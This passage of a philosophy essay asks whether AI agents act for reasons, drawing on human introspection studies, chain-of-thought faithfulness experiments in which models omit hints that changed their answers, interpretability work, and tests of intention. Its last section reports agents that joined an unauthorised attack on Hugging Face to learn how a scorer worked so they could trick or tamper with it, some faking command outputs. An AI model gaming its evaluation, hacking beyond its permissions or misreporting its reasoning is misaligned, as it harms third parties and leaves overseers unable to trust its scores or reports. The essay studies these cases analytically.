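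In Keshet's example, a model may write that people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking one, without treating either statement as binding on it. People also contradict themselves, but when someone points it out, they usually feel bound to give up one claim or explain how the two fit together.

Cappelen and Dever warn against inferring from a system's poor performance that it has no mind. Children give irrelevant answers and make things up, and adults remember events that never happened, but they all have beliefs. Aliens with perfect memories would be wrong to conclude that we have no minds because we can't recall what happened 742 days ago. This reply works well against anyone who cites a model's mistakes, but less well against anyone who cites its instability, which isn't a matter of performing badly. An agent that always shut the skylight an hour too late would be performing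 badly, but we could still say what it wanted. If an agent's actions depend on wording, we can't say what it wants, even if it happens to keep the floor dry.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. The first is that each session produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. The agent that plays chess on Tuesday wants to win, even though the one that wrote poetry on Monday had no interest in chess. In the skylight case, this afternoon's agent may have believed that rain was coming, whatever tomorrow's agent does with the same forecast. The reply is plausible for a session that lasts for hours and includes many decisions, but a session with one forecast and one command contains too little behaviour to support attributing any particular belief. We could always invent an agent to fit that behaviour, as Dennett invented a belief for his lectern.

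The second reply is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind the changing outputs. The agent would then believe the same thing throughout and say whatever it expected people to like. Its real reason for shutting the skylight would be that this would please Ruth, and its entry about the rain might be insincere. The reply is useful only if the supposed goal predicts which outputs will change and how. If the agent leaves the skylight open when given "wet from four" and Ruth comes home to a soaked floor, the goal of pleasing her doesn't explain its action well.

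Another response is that a model only plays parts. Murray Shanahan and colleagues recommended in 2023 that we think of a chatbot as playing a character, so that we can use words like "believes" without taking them literally. This makes sense of some odd behaviour. Anthropic had a version of its Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, run a vending machine business in its offices. Claudius claimed to have visited an address in person, and said it would make deliveries wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. If Claudius was playing a character, we don't have to work out what it literally believed about its clothes.

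Shevlin objects that role-play usually requires a player. An actor playing Othello isn't jealous, but he has his own reasons for sounding jealous, and these explain what we see on stage. If nothing in a model has beliefs or goals, it is unclear why treating it as a character predicts its behavior so well. Someone might answer that the model stitches together bits of human writing, like people who each add a line to a story after seeing only the end of the last one. Shevlin thinks this fits older models that had not had the second phase of training, but fits less well with systems that keep up a consistent personality, take in new information and cooperate with other agents.

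This does not quite prove that there is a player with beliefs and desires, since some other kind of mechanism might keep the performance consistent. But the skylight is a difficulty for anyone who says that it is all performance, because a fictional character cannot shut a real skylight. The command went to a real motor, so even if the character's concern for the floor is fictional, something real must explain why the command came when it did.

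Claudius's claim about the blazer also suggests that we need not explain everything a model does in the same way. The claim fitted nothing else Claudius could do, and Claudius probably made it because it had learned from text by and about people, who wear clothes. That is a cause but not a reason, like Anscombe's face at the window. But when Claudius ordered more of an item, its reason might have been that the item was selling well. We explain people's actions in both ways too. If Ruth is jumpy and leaps up at a single drop, her nerves may explain it better than any belief about the floor, but we don't doubt that she usually shuts the skylight for a reason.

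Shevlin proposes that belief comes in degrees along several dimensions, such as how much it responds to evidence and how freely it combines with other beliefs. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a relative, but they often do not draw the obvious conclusions, such as that the real relative is missing. Some philosophers say their state is halfway between believing and imagining. A language model's states might also be intermediate, but in a different way, because they can combine across a huge range of subjects but may last no longer than a conversation.

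People can then measure how much instability is too much, as they can with the noise in Dennett's pictures of black bars. Someone could give the household agent the same forecast in a hundred different wordings, and then a hundred different forecasts in the same wording. If what the agent did with the skylight depended mostly on the weather forecast and not on the wording, "because rain was forecast" would describe a real pattern, with a few lapses that need some other explanation. If it depended mostly on the wording, the rain would not be the agent's reason, whatever the agent wrote in the log.

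## Tests of whether a stated reason is the operative one, 1977 to 2026

Davidson's answer to his own "because" challenge was that the reason Ruth acted on is the one that caused her to act. Part of the question can therefore be tested by experiment, since removing something often shows whether it made a difference. If the household agent writes that it shut the skylight because rain was forecast, we can change the forecast and see whether it still shuts the skylight. Psychologists ran tests like this on people long before anyone ran them on language models, and found that people were not very good at identifying what had caused their actions.

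### Stockings, detergent and faces

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) report asking 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but when asked why, nobody mentioned the position of the stockings. When the interviewers asked directly whether position might have affected their choice, virtually all of them said no.

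In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later named a detergent. The researchers hoped that this pair would make them think of Tide. Eight such cues doubled the frequency of the expected answer on average, from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students still remembered the word pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

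Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when we explain our own behaviour, we usually pick whatever seems a likely cause, as we would for anyone else's. Their best evidence comes from an experiment in which students read an extract from a John Updike novel, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving they found the extract, but 86 per cent of those who had read it said that it had added to the impact. Students who had read the shorter version, and saw the description only afterwards, predicted almost exactly the effect that the others reported, so those who had read the full extract knew no more about what had moved them than people who were guessing.

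These findings count against Wittgenstein's suggestion that a person's sincere answer settles what her reason was. But if a cue raises the share of people who say "Tide" from 10 to 20 per cent, about half of those who say it would have said it anyway, and "my mother uses it" may be correct for them. Nisbett and Wilson accept that their participants may often have been right that something else mattered more, and that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

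Another difficulty is that being on the right caused some stockings to be chosen but was hardly anybody's reason for choosing them. A shopper may have reached the last pair, thought it felt finer than the others, and chosen it for that reason. If so, she stated her motivating reason correctly and was ignorant only of why the pair had felt finer. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that sceptical readings of the stocking case misidentify what introspection is supposed to tell us about.

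Comparing groups can't show which individuals were wrong. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to overcome this limitation. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. In three of the fifteen cases, he secretly handed over the other one.

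Participants noticed the switch at the time in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13 per cent. Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed something, the figure was still no more than 26 per cent. Participants did better when they could look for as long as they liked, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) reported similar results with jam and tea. People detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams tasted as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

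The people who did not notice the switch explained why they had preferred a face they had just rejected. Raters who did not know which photographs had been switched judged these explanations to be as confident, detailed and emotional as those given for unswitched photographs. Some explanations could not have been true of the original choice, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman said he liked her dark hair. Others were clearly about the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said he had chosen her because she smiled.

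So a person can sincerely and fluently give a reason that had nothing to do with what she did. The experiment doesn't show that our ordinary explanations are invented too, though Johansson and colleagues suggest this as a radical possibility because the false explanations looked no different from ordinary ones. True and invented explanations can look alike, and in ordinary life nobody switches the photographs. The participants also had little at stake in their choices, whereas Ruth would probably notice if her brother thanked her for opening the skylight when she had just shut it.

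### Hints that change a model's answer

A similar experiment on a language model needs no sleight of hand. Researchers use the name "chain of thought" for the steps that a reasoning model writes out before it answers, and call it faithful to the extent that it matches what in fact produced the answer. One way to test this is as follows:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
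2. Ask it again, adding a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. If the model switches to the answer in the hint, conclude that the hint made the difference.
4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

The third step is an interventionist test, which Turpin and colleagues used in 2023 on models that are now long out of date. They found that cues such as an expert's supposed opinion changed the models' answers, but the written explanations left the cues out. Anthropic's researchers repeated the test on newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025). When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Chains of thought that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

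Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a much larger version on twelve downloadable models. He used 498 questions, mostly on academic subjects, and six kinds of hint. One kind only rearranged the options and rarely worked. The table gives the results for the other five.

| What the hint said | Times it changed the answer | Chain of thought acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
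| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Hidden data attached to the question lists this answer as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Overall, the models acknowledged the hint 69.7 per cent of the time. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and bigger models did not do consistently better. Perhaps surprisingly, the models acknowledged hints from a stolen answer key more often than hints from a professor. Young also describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

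These percentages depend heavily on the details of each study. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 per cent, almost twice what Anthropic had found. He thinks his hints were more explicit and his standard for an acknowledgement was looser, and that the model may have changed in the meantime. The design may also overstate the influence of some hints, because a model that could easily have given either of two answers might have switched without any hint.

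The choice of standard makes the most difference for the professor hint. A program that looked for key words, and passed unclear cases to a panel of other models, counted an acknowledgement in 97.3 per cent of these cases. The figure of 53.9 per cent comes from Claude Sonnet 4, which Young asked to judge whether the reasoning *depended* on the hint rather than merely mentioned it. Suppose a model writes that a professor favours C, says it will work the problem out for itself, and then finds an argument for C. It has mentioned the professor but given the argument as its reason. Ruth could do the same by remarking on her brother's trumpet and then saying she shut the skylight because of the rain.

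Young also compared the chain of thought with the final answer, which is all that many users read. By a rough count of key words, about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young infers that the models recognise the influence and suppress it. A simpler explanation is that he had asked them to select exactly one answer, and a short reply will leave out most of the reasoning whether or not there was a hint.

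Models can also give unfaithful explanations when nobody has planted a cue in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to logically contradictory questions and support it with different reasoning each time. A model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether it is shorter. Neither explanation can be complete, because something other than the rivers' lengths is producing the "yes".

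Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's chain of thought affects its answer by cutting the reasoning short, adding mistakes to it, or paraphrasing it. The effect varied a great deal from task to task. If the answer stays the same whatever the reasoning says, the reasoning can't be what produced it.

A hint experiment shows that the content of the hint affected the answer, but not that the model took the hint to be a reason. The professor's opinion is some evidence that the answer is C, so a model could sensibly rely on it. But the opinion might also have just made one answer more likely to come out, as "ocean" and "moon" did with the students, and the counts would be the same in both cases. Failing the test also doesn't show that models have no reasons, since the people in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments failed it too.

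### Evidence from inside the network

*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that two other researchers have said such tests may measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another. Learning how the model reached those outputs requires examining its internal workings. Anthropic's researchers did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), tracing which internal features affected which others while the model added 36 and 59.

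The model added two numbers, one ending in 6 and the other in 9, using two parallel pathways. One pathway estimated that the total was about 92, while the other worked out that it ended in 5. Together these gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

The model clearly misdescribed its own workings, probably because it learned to add and to explain addition from different parts of its training. It is less clear that it gave a false *reason*. "How did you do it?" is a question about mechanism. If asked why it said 95, the model could give a good reason by answering that 36 and 59 make 95. People are no better at answering questions about mechanism. Nisbett and Wilson mention that someone who has just told you his mother's maiden name can't tell you how he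 came up with it.

In a more worrying case from the same study, the researchers gave the model a calculation that was too hard for it, along with a user's suggested answer. The model presented its written steps as the grounds for its answer, but internally it had worked backwards from the suggestion to find steps that would lead there. This internal evidence confirms what the hint experiments suggest from the model's behaviour. However, the method gave the researchers a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it covered only part of what the model was doing.

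Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) is more encouraging about what models can report. He recorded the internal activity that goes with a concept, added it to a model's activity during an unrelated task, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, and it hardly ever reported an injected thought when he had added nothing.

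In a further experiment he put an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. It usually answered that the word was an accident, but if he had also planted the concept of bread in its earlier activity, it was more likely to accept the word as its own, and sometimes made up a reason for it. This resembles choice blindness, but it also suggests that the model was checking the word against its own earlier states and not just rereading the text. The capacity fails four times out of five, in a situation no user would ever create, so it gives little support for trusting an entry in the household log.

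### Whether the agent would have acted otherwise

Both kinds of test start from what a system says about itself. Another approach is to ignore what it says and look for its reasons in what it does. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a formal test of this kind in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Suppose someone chose one action over another. Roughly, she intended an outcome if the other action would have become just as good for her once it was guaranteed to bring about that outcome too. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, staying indoors would be just as good for her, so by this test she intends them to grow.

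Suppose that Ruth thinks rain is 70 per cent likely. A wet floor would cost her 10, in whatever units we like, and getting up to shut the skylight costs 1. If she leaves it open, her expected cost is 0.7 × 10 = 7, so she shuts it. We can now ask which outcomes she intended:

- **A dry floor.** If the floor were certain to stay dry with the skylight open, leaving it open would cost nothing. That is at least as good as paying 1 to shut it, so she intended to keep the floor dry.
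- **A darker room.** Shutting the skylight also makes the room slightly darker, which she doesn't mind. If the room were going to get darker anyway, leaving the skylight open would still cost 7. So the darkness was only a side effect.

In the full definition, an agent intends an outcome only in the circumstances where guaranteeing it matters. On a day without rain, the floor stays dry whatever Ruth does, so she doesn't intentionally keep it dry. She intends the floor to be dry if it rains.

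Suppose Ruth has a second reason to shut the skylight. Her brother is playing the trumpet, the noise would make her worse off by 4, and shutting the skylight would keep it out.

| What we guarantee | Expected cost of shutting it | Expected cost of leaving it open |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 11 |
| A dry floor | 1 | 4 |
| Quiet | 1 | 7 |
| Both | 1 | 0 |

Neither guarantee alone would make leaving the skylight open as good as shutting it, but the two together would. In cases like this, Ward and colleagues look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the alternative as good as the action taken, and say that the agent intended everything in the set. Ruth therefore intended both a dry floor and quiet.

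But Davidson's point was that Ruth could have both reasons and act on only one of them, the one about the trumpet. The definition can't allow for that, because it derives her reasons from her beliefs and values by assuming that she acts on all of them.

Ward and colleagues' second definition does better. It depends only on whether the agent would in fact behave differently if the outcome were guaranteed, not on her beliefs and values. If Ruth would stay in her chair once the trumpet stopped, even with rain on the way, she intended the quiet and not the dry floor. Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree if the agent always does what is best for her, however we change her situation, and changes course only when she gains by it. This Ruth does not always do what is best for her, since she would risk losing 7 to save 1. But the second definition has the same problem with backup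 causes as before. If the rain would have made her get up anyway, she would again count as intending both the quiet and the dry floor.

An advantage of the behavioural test is that people can use it on machines. Ward and colleagues apply it to a program that had learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the character, it carried on to the end, so the program had not intended to get the coin. Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4. A user who said he might be having a heart attack asked whether to chew an aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help. When he added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 said yes to the aspirin, so by this test it had intended him to get help.

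A third trial probably gave the wrong result. GPT-4 translated some instructions from French for a user, but refused when he added that he already knew how to make the explosive they described. The test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him how to make it, since it refused once he was guaranteed to know. More likely, the added sentence also drew attention to what the instructions were for. It is hard to change only one thing when testing a language model, because any guarantee has to be given as more text.

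The same precaution applies to the household agent. We could tell it that a builder has laid a waterproof sheet over the floor and see whether it still shuts the skylight when rain is forecast. We would need to word this news in many ways and compare its effect with that of irrelevant news about the builder. If only the news about the sheet changed what the agent did, we would have good evidence that it had been shutting the skylight to keep the floor dry. The rain sensor would fail this test because it would still shut the skylight when the floor was covered.

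A thermostat, however, would pass a test of this kind. If we light a stove to guarantee that the room will be warm, the thermostat stops calling for heat. Strictly, Ward and colleagues require the system to change its policy, meaning its whole rule for responding to its situation, and a thermostat has only one. But when they tested GPT-4, they counted any real change in what it wrote, and by that standard the thermostat intends to warm the room. So a system can be sensitive to whether an outcome is already guaranteed without taking anything to count in favour of bringing it about. The definition also assumes that there was a decision, so it can't distinguish Davidson's unnerved climber from one who decides to let go.

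### What the agents were trying to find out

These are all experiments, but people also have to explain what AI agents did outside them. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI let three outside investigators work on its premises for six days, two from the research organisation METR and one from Redwood Research. Their report is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

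According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, the most common reason the agents gave in their chains of thought for taking part was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Others were looking for solutions to particular tasks, or for credentials and computing resources to share.

This is a reason explanation, of the sort Dray found in Trevelyan's account of Louis XIV. It cites the agents' goals and beliefs rather than the network's internal features or a law about what agents generally do. According to Greenblatt, the agents wrongly believed that the scorer would fail them if they had obviously cheated. That belief, rather than any fact about the scorer, explains why they wanted to get round the check they expected, just as Ruth's belief that it was raining explains what she did when the neighbour's sprinkler fooled her.

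The investigators' main evidence is what the agents wrote in about 1,300 transcripts, which include the raw chains of thought. This is better evidence than the shoppers' answers, because the agents wrote it while they were deciding what to do, whereas the shoppers were interviewed afterwards. But Young's models also wrote as they worked, and they left out some of what had influenced them.

The agents' behaviour provides some independent support. Within hours they had found a general way to produce the answers, but they carried on. If they had wanted only the answers, then by Ward and colleagues' test most of them should have stopped at that point. Wanting to know how the scorer would treat those answers explains why they continued. It also explains why they put so much effort into finding out how the scorer worked, which would otherwise have been pointless. This interpretation therefore fits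 the agents' behaviour fairly well, as Friedman and Duede require.

OpenAI had withdrawn the model behind most of the activity, so the investigators could not question it or run the obvious experiment of telling the agents that their score didn't depend on how they got their answers and seeing whether they lost interest. There was so much to read that the investigators relied on other OpenAI models to help analyse the transcripts, including one that had taken a small part in the attack. They found that agents had faked the output of some commands in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts, although the fakes they saw were harmless and easy to spot. Greenblatt says that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. That is some reason to take their chains of thought at face value, but his assessment rests partly on those same chains of thought.

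None of this settles whether the agents took anything to count in favour of what they did. The most suggestive case is an agent that worked out what another agent was doing, wrote that this was malicious and that it should avoid it, and didn't join. It seems to have treated this as a reason not to join. To find out whether that thought kept it out, someone would have to use Lanham and colleagues' method, restarting the agent from the same point with what it wrote removed, to see whether it joined.
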